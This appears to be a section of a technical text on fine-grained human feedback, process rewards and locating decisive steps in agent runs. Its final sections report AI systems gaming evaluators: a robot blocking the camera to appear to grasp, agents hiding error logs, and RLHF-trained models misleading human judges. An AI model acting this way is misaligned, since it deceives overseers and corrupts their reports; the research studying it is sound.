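Language models also learn from comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one, perhaps because the other contains a single false sentence. A single action can likewise decide a comparison between two runs of an *agent*, a language model that carries out a task through many actions, such as web searches or typed commands.

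| | Robot task | Written answer | Agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds | Prompt and text so far | Task, earlier actions and their results |
| Step | A movement | A token or sentence | A tool call, such as a search |
| What one label covers | A short clip | The whole answer | The whole run |
| Possible key state | The cup falls | A false claim | The agent adopts a wrong diagnosis |

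The analogy fails because the reward models work differently. In the robot tasks, the standard reward model scores each step and adds up the scores. For text, it usually takes the whole answer as input and outputs one number. A text reward model can therefore, without importance weights, give a good answer a score of 2 and give the same answer a score of −3 if one dangerous sentence is added.

The credit problem returns when the language model, which is the policy here, trains on these scores. *RED* (2024) describes the reward as zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole text. A second network usually helps assign credit by predicting the final score from the text so far, but it also has only one score per text to learn from.

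### Marking errors in an answer

Annotators can supply the missing detail by marking errors. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did this for answers to factual questions:

1. Annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and false or unverifiable claims, and noted any missing information.
2. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. One gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence for relevance, another does the same for the facts in each sentence, and the last scores the completeness of the whole answer.
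3. The policy received each reward at the end of the stretch it covers, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

For example, suppose an answer has two short, relevant sentences and the second is false. The first earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the second 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the policy learns which one to change.

Wu and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on preferences from the same annotators. On 200 test questions, people found its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred its answer overall in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

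Marking the errors in one answer took annotators about 6 minutes, roughly as long as comparing all six pairs among four answers. Two annotators rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of timing. A program scored the toxicity of a text after each sentence, and the policy was rewarded with the change in score. Apart from a constant, these changes add up to the same total as a single score at the end. The policy with sentence rewards reached a toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the policy with a single reward at the end.

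In a more recent study, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) turned marks into new comparisons (*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*). Annotators highlighted passages they disliked and ticked reasons. The language model that had written the answer then rewrote these passages one at a time, and each version became the preferred answer in a pair with the version before it. Four people judged the resulting models:

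| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two sampled answers, ranked by an annotator | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1,303 | 1634 |
| The same, cut to a smaller sample | 277 | 1620 |

A lead of 169 Elo points corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. Most of the gain remained with 277 pairs, so it came mainly from the kind of pair rather than the larger number of pairs. The study did not test rewriting without human marks, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from the rewriting.

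Marking adds proportionally much less time here than in the robot-clip example, because reading two long answers takes most of the time either way. Annotators took 455 seconds to compare and mark two answers, and 419 seconds to only compare them. By the earlier break-even formula, marking saves time if 100 marked pairs are more useful than about 109 plain ones. Agreement on the exact passages was negligible, but annotators were not asked to mark every fault, so two people could mark different passages without disagreeing.

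### Marking the first wrong step

For a mathematical solution, annotators can instead check one step at a time and stop at the first mistake. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, mostly using this rule. Annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and the reward model learned to predict these labels. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct.

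Suppose a solution has 12 steps. Step 7 contains the first error, 7 × 8 = 54. Steps 8 and 9 use the 54, step 10 correctly calculates something unrelated, step 11 contains a new error, and step 12 combines the results into a wrong answer. The labels depend on the rule:

| Rule | 1–6 | 7 | 8–9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Correct | Wrong | None | None | None | None |
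| Everything after the first error is wrong | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A step is wrong if it contains an error or relies on one | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

Marking the first error, at step 7, gives labels for seven of the 12 steps, and the annotator reads only those seven. Labeling the final answer would show only that the solution is wrong. If the first error was equally likely to be at any step, marking its position adds log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of information.

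Marking step 7 as the first error leaves steps 8 to 12 unlabelled, so the reward model learns neither that step 10 is right nor that step 11 contains a second error. This matters little when the model is only used to choose between finished solutions. If it gives step 7 a probability of 0.05, the product of the step probabilities can't exceed 0.05, whatever it predicts for later steps. But if the policy receives a reward for each step, the rewards after the first error are unreliable, because the model had no labels for such steps in training.

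*AutoPRM* (2024) uses the second rule, which avoids the gap but wrongly blames step 10. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of the third rule, which requires the labeler to trace which steps depend on which. In *ToolComp* (2025), annotators correct the wrong step and let the model continue from there. This replaces the original steps 8 to 12, but the new steps also get labels.

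Even the position of the first error depends on the annotation instructions. If step 4 states a true result without justifying it, a strict annotator marks step 4 and never reaches the false calculation in step 7. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a checker for mathematical proofs and labels the first unjustified step. The benchmark used to test the checker counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. The number of times the checker flagged a step too early by the benchmark's standard rose from 158 to 379 during training. The researchers suspect that the different rules explain most of this, but they have not tested it.

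Lightman and colleagues tested their reward model by using it to choose among 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions. It picked a correct solution for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. The two models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of model were trained on the same solutions, with a large reward model providing the labels instead of annotators.

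The choice of solutions to label also mattered. Lightman and colleagues mainly showed annotators solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step. In the experiment without human annotators, choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels as using a similar rule.

### Spreading the final score by attention

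If the only labels are comparisons of whole answers, the reward model's attention may show which tokens mattered. Verma and Metcalf used the attention of a world model to train a reward model. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead take a finished reward model and redistribute its score while the policy trains:

1. The policy writes an answer, and the reward model gives it a score R.
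2. The program reads off how much attention the reward model's last layer pays to each token when it computes the score, and scales these weights α_t to add up to 1.
3. Token t receives the reward b α_t R, and the last token also receives (1 − b) R. The setting b determines how much of the score to spread.

If the score is 2, b = 1, and five tokens have weights (0.05, 0.05, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), their rewards are (0.1, 0.1, 1.4, 0.2, 0.2).

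The total is still 2, so without discounting, every finished answer gets the same total reward as before and the best policy does not change. This argument is simpler than Chan and colleagues' proof, which treats the spread rewards as differences in a quantity that depends only on the text so far, even though the score and the attention weights depend on the finished text.

The method saves training steps rather than labels. The table shows average rewards during training.

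| Task | Score at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Replies to a user | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Attention clearly helped with the film reviews, where the policy needed less than half as many steps to match the best result of ordinary training. For replies to a user, spreading the reward evenly gave most of the improvement, and for summaries the differences were within the margin of error. An automated judge preferred the attention method's replies to those from ordinary training 69% of the time, but Chan and colleagues do not report the same comparison with evenly spread rewards.

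As in Verma and Metcalf's method, all rewards in an answer have the same sign, so a false sentence in an excellent answer can receive a large positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

### Training on the decisive tokens

DPO, which needs no separate reward model, brings back the equal pushes of the standard one. Let ℓ_t be the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to token t, minus the same quantity for the reference policy. With a weight w_t on each token, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers answer A is

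P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [Σ_A w_t ℓ_t − Σ_B w_t ℓ_t]))

where β is a fixed scale. Standard DPO sets every weight to 1. If the annotator chose A, training pushes the log-probability of each token in A up by β w_t (1 − P) and that of each token in B down by the same formula.

If two answers share an opening, DPO's upward and downward pushes on those tokens cancel. After the first difference, even identical words follow different text, so their pushes may not cancel. Suppose 100 tokens follow the first difference and 4 of them decide the label. Standard DPO puts 4% of the push on those 4. Weights of 1 for the decisive tokens and 0.1 for the other 96 raise that share to 4 / (4 + 9.6) = 29%. *TAB-PO* (2026) describes how the decisive tokens are diluted in structured outputs, where a few tokens contain the answer and most of the others are formatting.

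Researchers have proposed several ways to find the decisive tokens:

- *ConfPO* (2025) selects tokens by the policy's own confidence and ignores the rest.
- *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) selects them by how much their log-probability differs between the policy and a reference model. It also describes SePO, an earlier method that keeps high-scoring tokens from preferred answers and low-scoring ones from rejected answers.
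- *GAW-PO* (2026) keeps every pair but changes how strongly training penalises each token of the rejected answer.

All these scores come from models, not from annotators' marks. A policy's uncertainty can be high at a token because several harmless words would fit, and it can be low on a false claim. The selected tokens therefore need to be checked against annotators' marks, as do the steps that a foundation model picks.

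Marking the first error locates the mistake more directly. As *GAW-PO* summarises it, Step-DPO keeps the correct steps before the first error and compares a correct continuation with the wrong one. In the 12-step example, the pair would share steps 1 to 6, and the comparison would start at step 7.

DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair as long as the rejected one's falls further, and *GAW-PO* notes that this happens especially when the answers differ in only a few tokens. CH-Wang and colleagues saw DPO training collapse on their pairs of successive edits and used a different loss for them.

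### Finding the decisive step of an agent run

A failed agent run can contain dozens of actions and often contains more than one mistake. According to *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), annotators of the TRAIL benchmark found 841 errors in 148 runs, almost six per run. To pick one, *TrajAudit* (2026) adopts a definition from earlier work, in which the decisive step is the earliest one where a different action, with all earlier steps unchanged, would have made the run succeed.

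This definition is too broad for an agent that behaves partly at random. If the agent solves a task in 40% of attempts, a different first action could often have led to success, so step 1 may qualify even if nothing was wrong with it. In practice, researchers look for the step in several ways:

- A person or language model reads the run and judges. *FALAT* (2026) asks a model to separate the root cause from steps that pass the error on or merely show its effects.
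- A program scores each step and picks the lowest score, as in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026).
- A program compares the failed run with successful ones. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does this for web tasks, and if the agent got stuck in a loop, it marks the step at which the loop began.
- The researchers restart the agent from points in the run and see whether it succeeds.

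Finding the decisive error in an agent run takes people a long time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours marking these errors in runs by groups of agents, and they had to settle some disagreements by discussion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), one annotation typically took 30 to 40 minutes. When several people labelled the same run, the median gap between their chosen steps was 5 steps, and in a quarter of cases it was at least 46.

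Some studies report much higher agreement, but under favourable conditions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for longer runs with more code. The second figure excludes runs on which no two of the three annotators agreed. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 on their main labels, but both started from the same draft by a language model.

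Judging each action separately is easier than picking the one that decided the outcome. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), annotators judged whether single actions on a computer fitted the user's task, and agreed with a kappa of 0.84. A team that doesn't need to know the decisive step could collect these simpler labels instead.

### Testing the marked step by restarting the agent

Even if annotators agree on a step, the agent's chance of success may not have changed there. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent on real software problems, restored the exact state after various steps, and restarted the agent from those states an average of 331 times per run. The share of restarts that succeed estimates V, the chance of success from that point. The drop in V at a step is the negative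 advantage of the action taken there. The regret model also uses the negative advantage, but measures it relative to the best possible policy instead of the agent's own average behaviour.

Four recent language models also marked the first mistake in each run. The measured chance of success, V, did not drop at 66% of their 162 labels. The measurement could miss a moderate drop, since a typical label had 16 restarts before and after it, but V fell by 0.2 or more at only 4 of the 95 different steps the models marked. One human annotator labelled 30 of the failed runs, and V did not drop at 5 of the 10 labels that Shen and colleagues could check.

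The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, often when the agent read something and adopted a wrong diagnosis. The models more often marked the edit where the agent acted on that diagnosis. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds that the step people call decisive often comes after the agent first wrote down the false belief.

Many failures had no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for half of the total loss in V. The same was true of 40 of the 60 runs by a weaker agent. Forcing annotators to choose one step in such runs would make them label a key state where there is none.

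Shen and colleagues also calculated that restarting where V had fallen clearly below the value of a fresh start would raise the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting where the models marked a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because two of the four models also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

However, a step where V barely drops can still be worth correcting. Suppose the agent misreads an error message in 90% of attempts and then always fails, but succeeds 80% of the time when it reads the message correctly. Before this step, V is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and after a misreading it is 0. The drop is only 0.08 because V already reflects the agent's habit of misreading the message. Teaching the agent to read it correctly would raise its chance of success to 0.8.

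### Training on steps that change the outcome

To find such steps, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried better actions and checked the results. Their method, in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, works like this:

1. Collect runs in which the agent failed.
2. At each step, ask a stronger model for five alternative actions.
3. Ask a model to score the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. Keep steps where the original scores low and an alternative scores high, with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.65.
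4. Replace the original action with a high-scoring alternative and let the original agent finish the run.
5. If it succeeds, train the agent with DPO to prefer the alternative to the original action at that step.

On 103 questions that require research with tools, the success rate of a small agent rose from 35.9% to 49.5%. DPO on whole runs and DPO on model-scored steps each reached 38.9%. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the selection:

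| How they chose the training pairs | Pairs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores and completed runs | 671 | 49.5% |
| Completed runs only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Model scores only | 4,126 | 43.6% |

Checking the outcome gave better results with about a sixth of the pairs. Preparing the data took 19% more tokens than scoring every step without this check. No people labelled anything, but the method works only on tasks whose answers a program can check, so it can't show, for example, which sentence made an answer sound rude.

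Part of the gain came from the stronger model's actions rather than from finding the right steps. When the agent itself supplied the successful alternatives, the success rate rose to 42.7%, about half of the full improvement.

One successful continuation is also weak evidence that a step was decisive. If the agent would succeed 20% of the time whichever action it took, the probability that at least one of five alternatives leads to success is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. A team could guard against this by restarting the agent several times after both the original action and the alternative. With eight restarts after each, 6 successes against 1 would be fairly convincing (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test), but 2 against 1 would not.

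Other methods use the selected step as a starting point for practice. In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026), the agent looks for the step where it went wrong and retries from there, so it doesn't repeat the correct steps before it. This depends on finding that step correctly. *SCOPE* (2026) reports that larger models are generally better at locating errors, though on one measure a small model trained for the task beat a larger one without that training. Instead of looking for mistakes, *PivotRL* (2026) trains the agent on steps where some of its sampled actions succeed and others fail, because its training method learns nothing from steps where every action has the same result.

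## Testing the learned reward

Shen and colleagues could check a marked step by restarting the agent, because a program can test whether repaired software works. Most tasks in which teams learn a reward from preferences have no such program, so teams have to test the reward less directly. Several common tests can give good results even when the reward is wrong. One is accuracy on held-out labels, as Tien and colleagues showed with their feeding robot.

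### A task that can expose a bad reward

Before comparing reward models, it is worth training a policy on a reward that contains no information. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, did this for 17 sets of recorded behaviour from D4RL, a widely used benchmark collection. They replaced every reward in the recordings with zero, or with the average reward of the whole set, and trained policies from the recordings alone. They then calculated

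degradation = max(T − B, 0) / (T − W)

where T is the score with the true reward, and B and W are the best and worst of three other scores: with the average reward, with zero reward, and for a policy that acts at random. In the smaller maze, T is 104.4, B is 56.5 and W is 49.5, so the degradation is 47.9 / 54.9 = 87%.

| Recordings | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
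| Smaller maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 87.3% |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 86.3% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 623 | 616 | 587 | 1.2% |

Only 5 of the 17 sets reached a degradation of 20%. The training algorithm used here copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected, so with zero reward it copies all of them equally. Copying them equally works well enough if the recordings mostly show the task done well. In the mazes, the recordings show trips to random places, and only the reward identifies the goal.

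This casts doubt on some of the results for importance weights. Zhang and Kashima found that importance weights had a clear advantage over equal weights on two robot datasets, HalfCheetah medium and Hopper expert, where Shin and colleagues measured a degradation of 2.5% and 0%, respectively. Kim and colleagues used four locomotion datasets, two of which are the Hopper sets in the table.

The doubt isn't conclusive, because both studies trained their policies with different algorithms from the one Kim and colleagues used. With that algorithm, the equal-weight reward model scored 11.6 on the Hopper medium-replay set, compared with 83.1 for the true reward. So a bad reward can greatly lower the score on a dataset where a constant reward didn't lower it in another study. A constant reward leaves the policy copying the recordings, whereas a misleading one can steer it towards the worst of them.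 A team therefore has to run the constant-reward test with its own algorithm. If the constant reward scores about as well as the true one, a high score with a learned reward isn't evidence that the reward model learned anything.

When a dataset fails this test, the team can choose a goal that the recordings don't already show. Shin and colleagues taught an agent to circle an open maze counter-clockwise, using recordings of trips between random points that contained no complete circle. In a small study, all six participants taught the agent to do this with their own labels. In the medium maze, human labels led to a score of 122.6, well above the roughly 30 that an uninformative reward scores there.

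### Whose labels the result rests on

Labels from a script that sums all the rewards can't show whether people judge by key states, even if a weighted reward model does well on those labels.

Concentrated weights are not evidence of key states either if the training loss contains a sparsity penalty like the one Zhang and Kashima use. In the simplest textbook setting, with a squared-error loss and unrelated inputs, such a penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. Suppose a script's return depends on 50 kinds of state, one with a coefficient of 1.0 and 49 with coefficients of 0.1. If each kind occurs once, the 49 contribute 4.9 of the total of 5.9, or 83%. A penalty that takes 0.2 off each coefficient reduces the largest to 0.8 and the rest to zero. The learned reward then appears to have a single key state, although the labels depended mostly on the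 other 49 kinds.

Zhang and Kashima used held-out preferences to choose among penalty strengths of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They did not include zero, so the procedure could not have chosen a model without a penalty. Adding zero would take little extra work and would help test whether the labels depend on only a few states. As the penalty grows from zero, accuracy on held-out labels should hold up if they do and fall if they depend on many. A team can also fit the same model to human and scripted labels for the same queries. If the top tenth of the steps carries 70% of the weight with human labels and 65% with labels from a script that adds up all rewards, most of the concentration comes from the penalty or the task rather than from the human labelers.

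Kim and colleagues trained the same models once on their own labels and once on labels from a script that always preferred the segment with the higher summed reward, then compared the policy scores.

| Tasks | Equal weights, scripted | Preference Transformer, scripted | Equal weights, human | Preference Transformer, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 26.3 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 79.6 | 80.1 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
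| Robot arm | 77.3 | 77.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

If people rely on a few moments and the script doesn't, the weighted model's lead should be larger with human labels than with scripted ones. For the walking robots, it grew from 0.5 points with scripted labels to 21.3 with human labels. Memory alone doesn't explain this, since the model with memory and equal weights scored 71.0 with human labels, compared with 85.6 for the weighted model. In AntMaze, the lead grew in two mazes and shrank in the other two. For the robot arm, it hardly changed.

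The walking-robot result is the study's best evidence that weights suit human labels, but it comes entirely from the two Hopper datasets. On one Walker2d dataset, a lead of 11.4 points became a deficit of 0.8. As in AntMaze, the instructions told annotators to let one event, here an unsteady landing, outweigh the distance travelled. The comparison suggests that weights help with labels of that kind, but not that people would produce such labels without being told to.

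Kim and colleagues also measured how often human and scripted labels disagreed, and describe the rates as quite high in all tasks. In one AntMaze query, the scripted label favored the robot closer to the goal, while the person preferred the other because the first had flipped over. The researchers conclude that tests with scripted labels can be misleading. To judge a disagreement rate, we also need to know how often two people disagree about the same queries. If a script differs from each of two annotators on 22% of queries, and the annotators differ from each other on 20%, the script agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. If the annotators differ on only 5%, the same 22% means the scripted labels reflect a different standard.

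### Controls for the weights

Preference Transformer differs from the equal-weight model in more than how it weights states. A proper control keeps the same network, labels and training schedule, and changes only the weighting.

For the *uniform weights* control, the team sets every weight to one divided by the number of steps. Setting every weight to 1 instead would also change the scale of the returns, which alone could affect training. Verma and Metcalf ran a control of this kind when they tested Hindsight PRIOR with equal weights, and most of the method's advantage disappeared.

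*Shuffled weights* test whether it matters which steps get the high weights, or only that some steps do:

1. Train the weighted reward model and store its weights for all segments, including those held out for testing.
2. Train a new reward model with the stored weights held fixed.
3. Train another one after moving the weights along each segment by a random number of steps. Weights that run off the end re-enter at the start.
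4. Compare the two new models on the held-out labels and by the policies they lead to.

Moving the weights as a block, rather than shuffling them one by one, keeps neighbouring weights similar. The weights must then stay fixed, because a network that could still adjust them would undo the move. If the model with displaced weights does as well as the one with the original weights, the gain comes from having uneven weights, not from finding key states.

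The effect on a single prediction can be large. In the earlier four-step example, the third step of segment A had a reward of 2.0 and a weight of 0.85, and the annotator preferred A with probability 0.83. If the weights shift one step later, the high weight falls on an ordinary step, A's return drops from 1.715 to 0.195, and the probability falls to 0.52.

Comparing methods at equal annotation time is fairer than comparing them at equal numbers of labels, as the break-even calculation for marks showed. This also applies to demonstrations. If recording a demonstration takes five minutes and a plain comparison takes four seconds, one demonstration takes as long as 75 comparisons, so a method that uses one demonstration and 125 labels should be compared with a method that uses 200 labels and no demonstration.

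Such a comparison can include methods that use no labels. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 labels, which took a person less than an hour to give. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same movement by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

Labeling time has to come from a log, because rough figures can be hard to believe. Kim and colleagues report that people needed at most ten minutes for each of several datasets. Some of these had 500 queries, which leaves at most 1.2 seconds per query, although each clip lasts three seconds. Unless the figures are wrong, the annotators sped up the clips or answered before they ended. If they answered early, they can't have judged the clips by their endings.

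### Deleting the heavily weighted steps

Once the weights have passed these controls, the team can test whether the steps they pick out matter for the task. Zhang and Kashima propose a deletion test on expert recordings:

1. Rank all steps in the recordings by the size of their weight.
2. Delete the top 10%.
3. Train a policy to imitate what remains, and measure its score in the task.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and 40% deleted.

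The imitator copies recorded actions and uses no reward, so any drop in performance comes from the missing steps. For comparison, the researchers also deleted steps either at random or by the size of the predicted reward. They ran the test on four simulated robots but not on the Atari games, which had no expert recordings.

Deleting 40% of the steps at random did not lower the score for HalfCheetah, Walker2d or Hopper, but lowered it by about 10% for Ant. Deleting steps by weight lowered the score on all four tasks, and on the first three the drop was already significant after 10% of the steps were deleted. The amount of data lost can't explain the drop on those three, because deleting four times as many steps at random did not lower their scores.

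Zhang and Kashima describe their results for deletion by predicted reward in contradictory ways. In the figure caption, they write that it was effective only for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. In the text, they write that it had little effect on those two and began to work for Hopper after 20%. They conclude that weights indicate importance better than rewards do. That conclusion depends on this comparison, so anyone citing it should read the values off the plotted curves.

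The comparison also matters because random deletion is a weak control. The weight depends on the state, so similar states get similar weights and are deleted together. Suppose the expert recordings show an arm moving a cup, and closing the gripper takes 2% of the steps. Deleting by weight could remove all of these steps, so the imitator would never see the gripper close. Deleting 40% of all steps at random would leave about 60% of the gripper-closing steps, which is plenty. Any ranking that depends on the state, even a meaningless one, can leave gaps like this. A better control would delete randomly chosen groups of similar states, or rank the steps with an untrained network. Among the study's comparisons, the predicted reward comes closest to such a control because it also depends on the state.

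The test has two further limits. First, it measures whether an imitator needs a step, not whether the step decided a label. A robot may need its first stride to get going even if no annotator based a choice on it. Second, expert recordings contain few failures. If no expert recording of a cup being moved contains a drop, the test can't show whether a high weight on drops is right.

The masking test from the earlier pilot suits those states better, with the most heavily weighted steps as the candidate moments. It takes more human time than the deletion test, but it measures whether those steps decide labels.

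### People's ratings of the trained policy

A reward also has to lead to behaviour that people want. Kim and colleagues compared runs by agents trained on different rewards in the four AntMaze tasks, without knowing which agent had produced which run. They preferred the agents trained with Preference Transformer to those trained with either equal-weight model.

The raters were the researchers who had given the training labels. Their ratings are a good test of whether the policy meets the standard expressed in the labels, but they can't reveal faults that the raters overlook, because the raters would have overlooked them while labelling too.

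With 40 trials, only large differences stand out. If two agents were equally good, one of the two would still win at least 26 of 40 comparisons 8% of the time. The chance falls below 5% only at 27 wins. The raters also skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. Skipping them is reasonable for comparing agents, but a study should report how many pairs the raters skipped, since two bad agents can produce a lopsided result from the few pairs that remain.

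### What happens to a harm that people overlook

When annotators don't notice the arm touching a person's hand, the reward model learns nothing about the contact. The policy may then touch the hand more often, and the size of this effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose the proper penalty for a contact is 5. Two clips are equally good apart from the contact. An annotator who notices it rejects that clip with probability 0.993, and one who doesn't notice chooses at random. If annotators notice 20% of contacts, they reject the clip with probability

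0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

The Bradley-Terry model fits this 60/40 split with a penalty of log(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.4 for touching the hand. If reaching across the hand saves time worth 1, the policy learns to touch it, even though the harm is five times the benefit.

The problem gets worse when some contacts are easier to see than others. If annotators notice 90% of contacts in front of the arm and none behind it, the reward model learns a penalty of 2.8 for contacts in front and none for those behind. The policy then avoids touching the hand in front of the arm but still touches it behind, where people can't see. This happens even though nothing in the training aims to deceive anyone, because the policy maximises a reward that is accurate only for what people see.

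OpenAI describes an early example in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help evaluators judge depth. OpenAI gives no figures, so we don't know how often the trick fooled people or how completely the lines stopped it. But the case shows that the remedy can be a better view for the evaluators rather than more labels or a different reward model.

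### A theory of partial views

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what a policy learns when the annotator sees only part of what happens. Let G(s) be the true return of a sequence of states s, and let o(s) be what the annotator sees of it. The annotator forms a belief B(s' | o), the probability that the sequence s' took place given what they saw. They then judge by the return they expect under that belief:

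G_obs(s) = Σ_s' B(s' | o(s)) G(s')

With enough labels, the standard method learns G_obs, apart from a constant, and the policy maximises it. The annotator overestimates a sequence if G_obs(s) is higher than G(s), and underestimates it if it is lower. Lang and colleagues use the two errors to define two ways of going wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better to the annotator, and the annotator overestimates it more on average.
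- *Overjustification*: the annotator underestimates the policy less on average, but its true return is lower.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the policy that looks best to the annotator isn't truly best, it must show deceptive inflation (making its behavior look better than it is), overjustification (giving up true reward to make a good impression), or both. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages, and the annotator sees only the log. An empty log could mean that the agent never tried, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the error.

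Suppose installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. The table shows the average return when the annotator thinks there is a 0.5 or 0.9 probability that an empty log hides a failure.

| Policy | True return | As it looks at 0.5 | As it looks at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

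When the annotator's suspicion is 0.5, each hidden failure looks like −3 instead of −6, so hiding errors looks best and the policy learns to do it. Showing errors looks better only if suspicion exceeds 5/6. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification. If a successful step normally leaves no message, an agent facing a sceptical annotator learns to produce long logs that nobody wants. A robot that stops to hold the cup up to the camera would also be overjustifying.

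The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the annotator. This assumption fits a contact hidden behind the arm better than a contact that people notice 20% of the time. The proof also assumes that the annotator doesn't know the policy. An ideal annotator who knew exactly how the agent behaves could account for its misleading behavior and would judge it correctly on average.

Lang and colleagues also ask whether a program given the annotator's beliefs could learn the true return. Sometimes it could, but in other cases different returns lead to the same labels. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off the error messages, so the labels give only an average value for the two cases, and the program can't determine whether switching them off is bad. In a test with a simulated annotator and four settings of the software examples,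 the standard method never found the best policy. A method given the annotator's beliefs found it in three settings, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

In practice nobody knows these beliefs exactly, and they differ between people. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this line of theory. It represents a belief as a list of numbers that measure how strongly each feature is present in the behaviour the person thinks they saw. It then treats the feedback as a judgement of that behaviour instead of the actual one. If an annotator approves of a clip because the robot seems to hold the object, the approval would count towards holding objects and not towards placing a hand in front of the camera. The work is theoretical, with practical use a stated aim. A team could start by asking annotators what they think happened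 in a sample of clips and comparing the answers with the recorded states.

### People misled by trained language models

The strongest evidence with human evaluators comes from text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the output of language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trained the models on a reward meant to capture human approval. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. The researchers could check these judgments against correct answers and extensive test suites.

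| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, reward learned from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

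Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators put no less effort into the programs written after training. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, people mistook wrong outputs for correct ones far less often, so the cause was the flawed reward and not reinforcement learning itself.

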